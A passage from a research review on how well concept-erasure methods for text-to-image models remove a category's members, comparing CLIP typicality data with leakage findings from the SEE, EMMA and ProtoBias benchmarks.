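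A second test used a made-up property. People are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. Misra and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The models tended to repeat "can dax", so the researchers first subtracted the effect of that repetition. The remaining agreement with human ratings was again modest.

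Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) have since tested much larger models and examined the vectors inside them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* covers more than 40 models and combines three sets of ratings from the 1970s, for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers first tested whether the models separate the categories at all. An algorithm sorted the word vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, without seeing the category names. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older and fairly small Google model, scored 0.60.

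The models grouped birds with birds and furniture with furniture reasonably well, but they did much worse at ordering the items within each category. Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine similarity between each item's vector and its category's. The correlation with human typicality was below 0.2 for most models, and larger models did hardly any better. The input vectors of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, reached only 0.16. In the test by Misra and colleagues, however, larger models mostly matched human judgments more closely. The two results are compatible because a model's output can reflect typicality that its input vectors do not.

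Poor ratings are unlikely to be the cause, since Rosch's raters agreed so closely. The gradient may also be easier to detect between very typical and very atypical members. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that language models picked the more typical of two members more accurately when the two were further apart in typicality. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues extended the question beyond models trained on English in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*.

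### The encoder that steers Stable Diffusion

CLIP's vectors are the most relevant to concept removal because early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text network as their text encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Shani and colleagues included two small CLIP text encoders in their study. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested the larger ViT-L/14, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

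| What the researchers compared in CLIP | Study | Correlation with human typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors, 48 items | Shani and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Input word vectors, two larger sets of items | Shani and colleagues | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Word vectors at the layer that best separates categories | Shani and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Final text vector of the member and of the category name | Vemuri and colleagues | 0.41 |
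| Average picture of the member and of the category | Vemuri and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Pictures of the member and the category name | Vemuri and colleagues | 0.10 |

CLIP's text encoders match human typicality better than most language models do, at least in their input vectors. The match nearly disappears at the layer that separates categories best, possibly because a layer that places all birds close together leaves less difference between a robin and a penguin.

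The 0.41 is the most useful figure for predicting removal, because it comes from the right encoder and compares words like "robin" directly with the word "bird". One weakness is that Vemuri and colleagues counted an item as typical if many people named it when given 30 seconds to list members of the category, which partly measures familiarity, rather than using ratings. They also used CLIP's single summary vector for a whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each word. The figures from Shani and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their main text describes similarity to the category's name, but the notes to their detailed results describe similarity to the average of its members. Under a literal reading of those notes, a positive correlation would also mean disagreement with people, though the main text clearly treats it as agreement.

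The correlation of 0.41 between model distances and human typicality limits what an erasure experiment can find. Even if leakage followed the model's own distances perfectly, it would correlate with human typicality at only about 0.41, and a researcher would need roughly 45 category members for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. If leakage correlated at 0.7 with model distance, and typicality had no separate effect, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.29 and the researcher would need more than 90 members. Rosch's list has 54 birds. An experiment with ten birds that finds no typicality gradient is therefore weak evidence against one, unless the ten include extreme cases.

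### Pictures

Networks trained only on images match human typicality even less well. Vemuri and colleagues averaged the vectors for pictures of each category member and measured how close each member came to the category's overall average. The best image-only network reached a correlation of 0.15. CLIP's image network reached 0.27, perhaps because it also learned from captions. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) found a similar pattern in judgments of how alike 30 kinds of rock look. Models that handle both language and images agreed best with people, followed by CLIP's image encoders and then image-only classifiers.

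Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, studied typicality among pictures of the same thing, such as which of five photographs shows the most typical lemon. They compared typicality ratings for 7,500 pictures, covering 1,500 labels, with how close each picture lay to the average picture for its label. The best correlation between closeness and ratings was 0.40, and networks that classified images more accurately did not match the ratings more closely.

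In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) used the same human choices to compare prototype models with exemplar models. Their best model, a prototype model, correctly picked both the most and the least typical of five pictures 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and about 33% for predictions from other people's choices. But it didn't reliably beat the exemplar models, so this experiment doesn't settle whether an image network represents a category as one compact region or as scattered cases.

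### What generators draw for a bare category name

Image models may not reliably produce members of a category when prompted with its name. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, took broad terms from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and generated 32 pictures for each. An image classifier then estimated the probability that each picture showed some member of the named category. The average was 0.33 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.30 for version 2.0. The list includes terms as vague as "organism", and the classifier distinguishes only 1,000 kinds of object, so the figures for common words like "bird" are probably much higher. Still, an engineer who erases a broad term should first check that prompting with it produces members of the category.

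When a name does work, the pictures tend to be repetitive. *GRADE* (2024) found that nearly every concept had at least one default depiction, and that larger models produced less variety. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) found an extreme case in pictures of Vienna's landmarks. St. Stephen's Cathedral made up 97% of the landmarks from OpenAI's GPT Image 1, and the Karlskirche made up the rest. This resembles a typicality gradient, but the study calculated it from the models' output alone, without human ratings of the landmarks.

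A model can often generate things that it rarely generates by default. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared images from general prompts with images from prompts that specified a colour, material or breed. An older Stable Diffusion model seldom varied the colour of refrigerators by default, but it usually produced the right colour when the prompt named one. Larger models followed specific prompts more reliably but produced less varied images from general ones. An engineer who checks an erasure by prompting "a bird" a thousand times may therefore never see a penguin, before or after the edit, even if the model can still generate one when prompted for it.

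Teotia and colleagues also studied a model whose training images they could inspect, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety of those images and the variety of the model's default output. Defaults may therefore depend more on which pictures are common online than on which members people consider good examples. For example, penguins could be unusually central for an image model because people photograph them so much.

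*Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) reports that when a prompt names something very specific, generators tend to draw the broader concept and leave out the features that distinguish the specific one. If the name of a rare finch produces a generic small bird, erasing "bird" may well remove the finch too. Leakage could then rise from robins to penguins and fall again for obscure birds that the model never learned to draw separately.

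### Scores that favour typical pictures

Researchers often use automatic scores to decide whether an erased concept is still present, and these scores have their own typicality gradient. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built a benchmark called ProtoBias to measure it. A prompt might ask for a bird on a rock with a tree stump in a certain position. One picture shows a penguin with the stump in the right place, and the other shows a robin with the stump in the wrong place. The penguin picture is correct because both animals are birds and only the stump's position differs from the prompt. They built 45,400 such pairs and compared the scores with human choices on 900 of them.

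| Share of pairs in which the correct picture won | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| CLIPScore (similarity of CLIP's picture and text vectors) | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| VQAScore (a model answers whether the picture shows the text) | 51% | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 54% | 51% |

CLIPScore's results are the strongest evidence of bias. A score that ignored the tree stump would be right about half the time, so 25% means something about the typical animals raised their scores. VQAScore and GPT-5 are near 50%, which could just mean they often missed the detail. Roy and colleagues also counted ties as failures, which penalises a judge that gives both pictures the same mark.

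A bias like this could make an erasure test miss penguins that the model still generates. If a researcher counts a bird as present whenever its similarity to the text "a bird" exceeds some threshold, penguins will fall below the threshold more often than robins. Dividing the count after removal by the count before it corrects for this only if the detector misses the same share of penguins both times, which it would not do if the edit left penguins looking slightly odd.

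The example below uses the same invented counts of robins and penguins, but the detector now finds two thirds of the penguins before removal and one third afterwards.

| Prompt | Real birds before and after | Real residual rate | Detected birds before and after | Measured residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | 96, 24 | 0.25 | 96, 24 | 0.25 |
| a penguin | 60, 24 | 0.40 | 40, 8 | 0.20 |

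The true survival rate is higher for penguins than for robins, but the measured rates show the opposite. It would help to have the detector look for penguins instead of birds, and to have people check a sample of pictures from before and after the edit.

The size of the problem in practice is unclear. Vemuri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between typicality and how well CLIP matched a member's pictures to the category name, which seems to conflict with the strong bias in ProtoBias. But ProtoBias uses extreme contrasts, such as penguins with robins and platypuses with dogs, while Vemuri and colleagues ranked whole categories and mostly removed the backgrounds from the pictures. The bias may therefore matter mainly for the least typical members, which are the ones a test of the typicality hypothesis depends on.

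### Which distance a test can measure

Since human typicality and model distance agree only loosely, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

| Kind of test | Human typicality | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Named members, after erasing their category | Yes, if they include very good and very poor examples | Only if someone measured the vectors before the edit |
| Synonyms and descriptions | No, because ratings rank members and not phrases | Yes, including distances between synonyms |
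| Near non-members | No, because they are outside the category | Yes, and a fair comparison with members requires it |
| Erasing additional members | Only if the researchers chose them by typicality | Yes, if the researchers measured how far apart they are |
| Measurements inside an image model | Only by comparison with ratings | Yes, directly |
| Unlearning in a language model | Yes, if the test compares typical and atypical members | Yes, but in that model's vectors and not CLIP's |

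Members on which the two orders disagree would be the most informative, such as cars in a model that places "car" far from "vehicle".

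## Subtypes and compositional prompts after a category is erased

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing a category also removes its named members and combinations that include its name. Its benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), sorts 79 everyday objects into 11 superclasses such as vehicle, animal and furniture. Each object can take a size (small, medium, large), a colour (red, green, blue) and a material (wooden, rubber, metallic), or any subset of these, which gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

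Saha and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which trains a very small add-on to the network. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 images for each model, using the same random starting noise before and after removal. They then tested the images for the concept with four automatic checkers. CLIP picked the best-fitting label from a list, and three vision-language models answered questions like "Is there a car in the image?" The four sets of results mostly agree, so the figures below are from CLIP unless stated otherwise.

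SEE covers two of the three meanings of "peripheral". When the erased prompt is an object, like "car", every test prompt still contains that word, and only what it is combined with varies. For an erased superclass, like "vehicle", the test prompts name members without using the erased word.

### Adding words to the erased name

Before removal, CLIP found the object in 92.7% of the images.

| Method | Object detected after removal | Residual rate |
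|---|---|---|
| RECE | 23.1% | 0.25 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 0.27 |
| MACE | 28.7% | 0.31 |
| UCE | 30.0% | 0.32 |
| ESD | 32.8% | 0.35 |
| SPM | 34.4% | 0.37 |

The bare name is only one of the 64 prompts for each object, so these figures are almost entirely averages over combinations. Removal works much better on the bare name. For "cup", detection fell from 92% to 8–10% with the four methods that Saha and colleagues list. In one of their examples, all the methods erased "bird" but still produced a red bird.

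Saha and colleagues measured the distance between a test prompt and the erased one by counting attribute changes and by taking the cosine similarity of the two prompts' CLIP text vectors. In the attribute count, "red car" is one step from "car" and "small red wooden car" is three. By both measures and with all the methods, prompts close to the erased one seldom produced the object, but it appeared more often as the distance grew. The averages for four of the methods were nearly the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

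This matches the first of the four predictions, that leakage grows with distance from the erased prompt. It is less clear that *unusual* combinations leak more, because SEE's longer prompts are also its stranger ones. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 48 specify a material, so they include combinations such as rubber zebras and wooden broccoli. Every word placed before "zebra" changes its vector, even in an ordinary combination, so extra words alone could weaken the edit.

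Comparing prompts of equal length could separate the two explanations. "Large red metallic fire hydrant" and "small blue wooden fire hydrant" each add three adjectives to the erased name, but the first describes a fairly ordinary hydrant and the second a very odd one. If oddness matters, the second prompt should still produce a hydrant more often after erasure. Saha and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their images would allow it.

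The ranking of the methods fits the distance account. RECE and AdvUnlearn leaked least, and they are the two methods that search around the erased prompt. Their searches probably cover part of the region between "car" and "red car".

Saha and colleagues also list the objects that were easiest and hardest to erase. Each figure below is an average over an object's own 64 prompts after that object was erased by name.

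| Erased object | Original model | After UCE | Residual rate, UCE | After SPM | Residual rate, SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 37.3% | 9.5% | 0.25 | 21.4% | 0.57 |
| Bed | 38.1% | 10.3% | 0.27 | 22.3% | 0.59 |
| Toaster | 38.2% | 11.0% | 0.29 | 27.0% | 0.71 |
| Car | 95.3% | 34.5% | 0.36 | 81.3% | 0.85 |
| Couch | 96.7% | 34.5% | 0.36 | 84.1% | 0.87 |
| Teddy bear | 97.4% | 34.7% | 0.36 | 85.9% | 0.88 |

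By raw count, cars survived UCE 3.6 times as often as forks, but by residual rate only 1.4 times as often. Forks seemed easier to erase mostly because the original model produced a fork in barely more than a third of the images. The remaining difference may mean that objects a model draws reliably are harder to remove. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which most methods erased proper nouns successfully, while "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult to erase. However, Saha and colleagues chose these six objects because they had the most extreme counts after removal, which exaggerates the gap.

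The table can't show whether typical members are easier to erase than atypical ones, because fork and car are each a whole erased category, not members of one category that differ in typicality.

### The pet-fish problem

Counting attributes assumes that each added word moves a prompt equally far from the category. Osherson and Smith's (1981) pet-fish example makes this hard to believe. In Hampton's (2017) retelling in *Compositionality and Concepts*, typical pets are cats and dogs and typical fish are cod and trout, but the typical pet fish is something like a goldfish or a guppy, which has little in common with any of them.

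A simple rule from fuzzy logic gives an item in a combined category the lower of its scores in the two parts. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that a guppy gets 0.6 as a fish and 0.3 as a pet. It then gets 0.3 as a pet fish, though most people would put it close to 1. Under this rule, an item can never be a better example of the combination than of either part.

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, use this to argue that concepts can't be prototypes. They reason that people can form an unlimited number of new concepts, so concepts must be built systematically from their parts, and prototypes don't combine systematically. A common reply is that people construct a new prototype for the combination and adjust the properties that clash, so that a pet fish has scales although most pets have fur.

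Concept removal doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved, because an image model only has to assign the phrase "pet fish" some position, by whatever means. The text such models learn from probably contains the same pattern. *The Pet-Fish problem on the World-Wide Web* reports it in word associations on web pages, where words like "guppy" or "goldfish" are more strongly associated with "pet fish" than with "pet" or "fish" alone.

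An attribute that a category's ordinary members already have shouldn't move a phrase very far from the category. So after an engineer erases "fish", "pet fish" may leak much more than "river fish", although each adds one word. Likewise, "blue broccoli" should leak more than "green broccoli", although SEE's attribute count puts both one step from "broccoli".

Saha and colleagues' cosine measure compares whole phrases, so it can register differences like these. But the cosine probably also falls as words are added, so the two trends they report may be largely the same trend measured twice. Plotting leakage against cosine for prompts of the same length would show whether the cosine predicts leakage independently of length.

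### Attributes that outlast the object

When an edit suppresses a noun, the adjectives that described it are still in the prompt. Saha and colleagues tested whether these attributes move to other objects, using two-object prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" and erasing the first object. The second object wrongly had the first one's attribute in 35% of the original model's images. After removal, the figure ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM. In one example, after "bench" was erased, the model drew a wooden bird for a prompt about a wooden bench and a bird.

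| Attribute on the wrong object | Original model | After removal, four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 55% | 67% to 76% |
| Colour | 20% | 46% to 50% |
| Material | 30% | 40% to 60% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks most, but size also leaked most in the unedited model. Colour leakage increased most relative to the unedited model, more than doubling under every method. Attribute leakage is separate from leakage of the erased concept itself, but the two can occur together. After the removal of "couch", prompts for a large couch and a donut still produced a large couch in 58% to 66% of the images, and a large donut in 74% to 83%.

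We would expect orphaned adjectives if the edits act on the vector for a word and leave the rest of the prompt mostly alone. But the edits might also have made the models worse at matching adjectives to nouns in general.

### Damage to combinations without the erased concept

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured that general damage. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 17 ways and scored the edited models on unrelated prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They studied harm to ordinary combinations, so they report no leakage rates for unusual ones.

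Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 12 of the edited models on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions appear. Three methods (SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff) did so much damage that the models often failed to produce even a single requested object. The other nine did much better on average, a figure calculated here from the paper's individual scores.

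| GenEval task | Original model | Average of the nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Two objects | 35.1% | 26.8% |
| Right colour | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| Right number | 28.1% | 26.3% |
| Right position | 3.3% | 2.4% |

These nine methods didn't affect the models' success with single objects but reduced their success with pairs by about a quarter. The position scores aren't very informative, since the original model already failed 97% of the time. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the average loss over all 17 edits was 41% for left-right and similar spatial relations, 29% for colour, 26% for texture and 23% for counting, but only 10% for shape. The three destructive methods increase all of these average losses.

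All six of SEE's methods are among the 17, so it's possible to set the two studies side by side.

| Method | SEE: object detected after removal | Nudity removed | Change in average T2I-CompBench++ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 23.1% | 97.5% | −5.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 100% | −36.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 89.5% | −16.6% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 93.5% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 93.0% | −10.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 59.0% | +0.4% |

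Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that stronger removal consistently reduces compositional ability more. Their results broadly support this, with some exceptions. The ACE method removed nudity from 99.5% of the tests without changing the average score, and RECE leaked least in SEE with a fairly modest loss of compositional ability.

These results make general damage an unlikely explanation for the attribute leakage reported in SEE, at least for UCE. UCE lowered the colour score by only 1.6% in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests. In SEE, the colour of an object removed by UCE ended up on the other object in 50% of the images, up from 20%. The two studies removed different things, so the comparison isn't exact. AdvUnlearn halved the colour score, so general damage could account for much of its leakage.

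Editing can also make a surviving concept harder to detect if it damages the model's ability to draw two objects together. The model will then leave the bird out of some pictures of a bird on a bicycle even if it can still draw birds well, and the residual rate for that prompt will understate how much of the concept survives. This matters less for SEE's main results, because those prompts contain a single object. If anything, it means that leakage rises more steeply with complexity than the measurements show.

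### Erasing the variants one at a time

Since "red couch" can survive the removal of "couch", an obvious remedy is to erase the variants too. Saha and colleagues tried erasing them all at once and one at a time, and found that one at a time worked considerably better. When they targeted all 63 variants of "couch" and all 63 of "teddy bear" at once, the edited models still generated both objects. When they targeted the variants one at a time, none of the models generated a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

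For UCE, the formula suggests part of the reason. As a simplification, treat the vectors for "red couch", "large couch" and "wooden couch" as identical, with length 1, a ridge of 1 and no preserved words. One edit then closes half the gap between the old output and the replacement's. With $k$ variants, the share of the gap that each procedure closes is

$$\text{together: } \frac{k}{k+1},\qquad \text{in sequence: } 1-\Bigl(\frac12\Bigr)^{k}.$$

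For three variants, the figure is 75% for the joint edit and 87.5% for the sequence. The ridge penalises the joint edit for all of the change from the original matrix. In a sequence, each edit starts from the matrix produced by the previous one, so the penalty restarts from zero. With a small ridge of 0.1, the difference almost disappears (97% against 99.9%), so the restarting penalty can't be the whole explanation unless the ridge is large.

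Methods that fine-tune the model may benefit simply because 63 separate runs could add up to more training, which might also do more harm elsewhere. For this experiment, Saha and colleagues report only how well the target disappeared, not how much other concepts were damaged, so one can't tell whether the sequence is a better procedure or just more training. Their examples are also all single objects, so the experiment doesn't test whether erasing "car", "bus" and "boat" in turn would remove "vehicle".

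### Erasing a superclass by name

Removal nearly always fails when the erased prompt is a superclass. Saha and colleagues, for instance, erased "vehicle" and then prompted for its eight members and all of their variants. They used CLIP to match each image to one of the 11 superclass names and so check whether it still showed a vehicle.

| Erased superclass | Some of its members | Original model | After removal, six methods | Residual rate |
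|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | car, bus, boat | 95.7% | 91.6% to 95.4% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Outdoor | bench, stop sign | 91.0% | 88.9% to 93.3% | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Animal | dog, bird, giraffe | 92.6% | 89.7% to 94.8% | 0.97 to 1.02 |
| Appliance | oven, toaster | 91.0% | 87.8% to 91.0% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Food | apple, pizza | 94.3% | 87.9% to 93.8% | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Furniture | chair, couch | 97.0% | 89.4% to 97.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 |
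| Sports | kite, surfboard | 88.3% | 81.0% to 84.8% | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Electronic | laptop, tv | 86.0% | 78.6% to 81.2% | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Accessory | tie, handbag | 91.7% | 75.4% to 81.6% | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Indoor | book, teddy bear | 86.0% | 57.4% to 62.2% | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Kitchen | fork, bowl | 94.5% | 58.9% to 66.1% | 0.62 to 0.70 |

Every method left detection above 80% in seven of the eleven superclasses. Electronics fell just short, mainly because the original model's images of electronics were already harder to recognise. Their residual rates were about as high as those for sports equipment. In these eight superclasses, no method removed more than a tenth of what the original model produced, and a few residual rates slightly above 1 suggest that some edits had no measurable effect.

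A classifier that must choose one of 11 labels could label an image "vehicle" when it contains no vehicle, since an empty road may look more like "vehicle" than "food". The yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, and their results were similar. Qwen 2.5 VL, one of the vision-language models, classified 92% to 95% of the images as still containing a vehicle after four of the methods had erased "vehicle".

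Kitchen and indoor items are the exceptions, at 57% to 66%. Both categories are named for places, and a fork is not an example of a kitchen. Erasing "kitchen" may remove the kitchen from the background of an image, making a checker less likely to choose "kitchen" even if the fork is still visible. Some of the apparent removal could therefore be a change in the background. However, "outdoor" is also a place, and its members survived almost completely, so this explains at most part of the result.

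### Cars survive the removal of "vehicle"

If concept removal suppressed a category's most typical members and missed the atypical ones, erasing "vehicle" should remove cars first, since people rate them among the best examples. Saha and colleagues show examples in which cars survive, but publish only the average over all eight vehicles.

The average is still high enough to settle the matter. MACE lowered average detection the most, by 4.1 points, or a total of 33 points across the eight vehicles. Assuming none of the other seven became easier to detect, cars lost at most those 33 points, and prompts for cars still produced a vehicle in at least about 63% of the images. RECE's total loss was 2 points, so on the same assumption it barely affected cars.

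Erasing the category's name therefore left most of its members intact, including the typical ones. This counts against the simple typicality hypothesis, but not against suppression that fades with distance, if "vehicle" and "car" are far apart in the model. The superclass results aren't broken down by distance, so we can't check whether nearer members were suppressed slightly more.

The pattern also differs from the fourth prediction, that an edit would affect only one cluster of members. A total loss of 33 points is too small to remove even one of the eight vehicles. The edits seem to have affected the word rather than any cluster.

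Comparing the methods supports this. RECE and AdvUnlearn did clearly better than UCE on combinations, with detection of 23% and 25% against 30%, but averaged over the superclasses, detection was between 83% and 85% for all three. Searching near the erased prompt apparently reaches "red car" from "car", but not "car" from "vehicle". In *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that a method that looks up the members in WordNet had average detection of 10.0% on the same test, compared with 29.5% for the method they built on.

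### No direct test of typicality

SEE doesn't test robins or penguins. Its objects are everyday categories like "bird" and "dog", and their only subtypes are combinations such as "red bird", not species or breeds. Its superclasses do have named members, but they are very broad, and erasing a very broad category is least likely to affect its members. Erasing "bird" could affect robins quite differently, since people often caption a picture of a robin "bird".

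Rescoring Saha and colleagues' images member by member is possible in principle, but it would give only eight vehicles and six pieces of furniture to compare with human ratings, far fewer than the 45 or more members that such a test needs. Most residual rates are also above 0.9, which leaves very little suppression for typicality to explain.

Repeated searches of preprints found no study that erases a category and then scores its members by rated typicality. Such a study could use Rosch's ratings, which have long been available and which Misra and colleagues have already used to test language models.

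Two recent papers use similar vocabulary. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites Rosch for the idea that some examples represent a category better than others, and ranks texts by how prototypical they are of the material to be forgotten. The ranking comes from a classifier that estimates how much more likely a text is to belong to the unwanted material than to the material worth keeping. The paper uses this ranking to choose which texts to delete, not to measure which category members survive. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) extracts its prototypes from the image model itself, so a prototype there is whatever the model has grouped together. Models and people agree only loosely about typicality, so that prototype may look nothing like the bird a person would choose as typical.

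## Synonyms and descriptions that avoid the erased word

SEE didn't test unusual wording, such as asking for an ordinary dog without saying "dog". The benchmark in *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests such wording on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of unsafe content.

They tested five methods. Three of them, ESD, UCE and MACE, also appear in SEE. Concept Ablation (CA) trains the model to treat "cat" as it treats a broader term like "animal", and Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains the cross-attention layers to give the erased word almost no weight. FMN ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others on version 1.4.

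### From the name to a long description

For each erased object, the prompts move step by step away from its name.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts per object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | cat |
| Prefixed name | 10 | cutecat |
| Variant | 10 | kitten |
| Short description | 5 | a common fruit with smooth skin and a core with seeds (for "apple") |
| Long description | 5 | the same fruit, with its crunchy flesh and its use in juice and pies |

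ChatGPT wrote the variants and the descriptions. It had to list synonyms, aliases and nicknames as variants, but some that it listed, such as "kitten", are subtypes, so this step mixes unusual wording with category membership. The descriptions avoid both the name and its variants.

People can usually tell what the descriptions refer to. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers read 94 descriptions and chose the concept from five options. They correctly identified every object, 93% of the celebrities and 80% of the artists' styles. The test was fairly easy because two of the four wrong options were random. *HOSE* (2026) cautions that descriptions written by a language model can be repetitive and may not resemble what real users type.

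### Residual rates for objects

Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt, and a classifier looked for the erased object. They report the share of images *without* it, which they call erasing ability. For MACE and long descriptions, this score is 70.5%, so the object still appeared in 29.5% of the images. The unedited model's score on the same prompts is 23.2%, so it drew the object in only 76.8% of them. The residual rate is therefore

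$$R=\frac{100-70.5}{100-23.2}=\frac{29.5}{76.8}=0.38 .$$

For the bare name, the same calculation gives 1.4/94.3, or about 0.015. The other residual rates below also come from the published scores.

| Kind of prompt | Object present, unedited model | MACE | ESD | UCE | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Prefixed name | 76.1% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
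| Variant | 59.1% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Short description | 70.7% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Long description | 76.8% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.03 |

After erasure with MACE, an object is about 26 times as likely to appear from a long description as from its name. The ratio is between 4 and 5 for ESD and less than 2 for UCE.

UCE's gradient is flatter partly because UCE more often still generates the erased object when the prompt names it. Wei and colleagues had UCE replace each object with a more general category, such as "cat" with "animal", and a picture of an animal may well show a cat. They had MACE replace objects with "sky", which avoids this problem.

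Judged by residual rates, CA removed about a tenth of the objects requested by name and none of those requested by short description. Its erasing ability score is higher for short descriptions (25.7%) than for names (16.5%), but the unedited model already omits the object for 29.3% of short descriptions and only 5.7% of names. FMN removed nothing in either case, with residual rates of 1.01 to 1.04 against its own base model. Wei and colleagues also attribute both methods' better scores on descriptions to the original model's trouble with such prompts.

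Prefixed names such as "cutecat" bring back the erased concept surprisingly rarely. MACE's rate is 0.03 for these names, compared with 0.31 for SEE's combinations, and the rates for ESD and UCE are also much lower than in SEE. SEE's prompts add as many as three separate words, while the prefixed names attach a single word without a space, so modifiers may matter only as they accumulate. The two studies also used different checkers and settings, so I would treat "cutecat" as only a weak test of unusual combinations.

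Another way to handle the baseline is to screen the prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps only those for which the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the concept in all five trial images. This makes the counts after removal easier to interpret, but it also discards wordings for which the model sometimes failed to draw the concept, probably including many of the most unusual ones.

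### Celebrities, styles and logos

MACE's residual rates also rise from names to descriptions in the other four domains, but from much weaker baselines.

| Domain | Concept present, unedited model: name | Short, long description | MACE residual rate: name | Short, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 4.0%, 7.5% | 0.03 | 0.53, 0.32 |
| Artists' styles | 67.8% | 18.6%, 10.9% | 0.05 | 0.62, 0.63 |
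| Logos | 42.7% | 20.0%, 15.8% | 0.24 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% | 24.7%, 39.4% | 0.35 | 0.85, 0.88 |

The celebrity scores are almost useless for measuring removal, because the unedited model already has an erasing ability of 96.0% and 92.5% on descriptions of celebrities. MACE, ESD and UCE all score above 97%. Stable Diffusion rarely draws the right face from a description, even one as specific as a mention of Aziz Ansari's role in *Parks and Recreation*. After CA, the classifier found the right celebrity in 9.3% of the images from short descriptions, more than twice as often as before removal. CA is unlikely to have taught the model anyone's face, so differences of a few points are probably noise or false positives.

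False alarms could also account for part of the rise for styles and logos. If the classifier wrongly detected an artist's style in 5% of images, both before and after removal, the true residual rate for long descriptions of styles would be 1.9/5.9, or 0.32, instead of 0.63. The results for objects are much better evidence, because the unedited model draws objects from descriptions more than 70% of the time.

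### An ordinary dog without the word "dog"

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, models edited to erase "dog" still produce dogs when prompted for a loyal, energetic companion that has a wagging tail and is eager for a walk.

ChatGPT described this dog using attributes that most dogs share, so the dog has the high family resemblance of a typical member, but the words in the prompt are far from the category's name. If removal destroyed the model's ability to draw typical members, this dog should be the hardest to recover.

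Unusual wording and unusual images are therefore separate things, and an experiment could vary them independently.

| | An ordinary dog | An unusual dog |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains "dog" | "a dog" | "a hairless dog with a mohawk" |
| Prompt avoids "dog" | "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" | "a flat-faced lap pet with long silky hair" |

If removal destroys typical images, prompts for ordinary dogs should produce dogs less often than prompts for unusual ones, however they are worded. If it mainly cuts the link between the word and the image, prompts that contain "dog" should produce dogs less often than prompts that avoid the word, whatever the dog looks like. EMMA mostly compares "a dog" with "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" and finds a large difference, even though both describe an ordinary dog. This is good evidence that wording matters and that the model can still produce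 typical images after removal. The benchmark doesn't systematically test unusual dogs, so it doesn't show how removal affects them.

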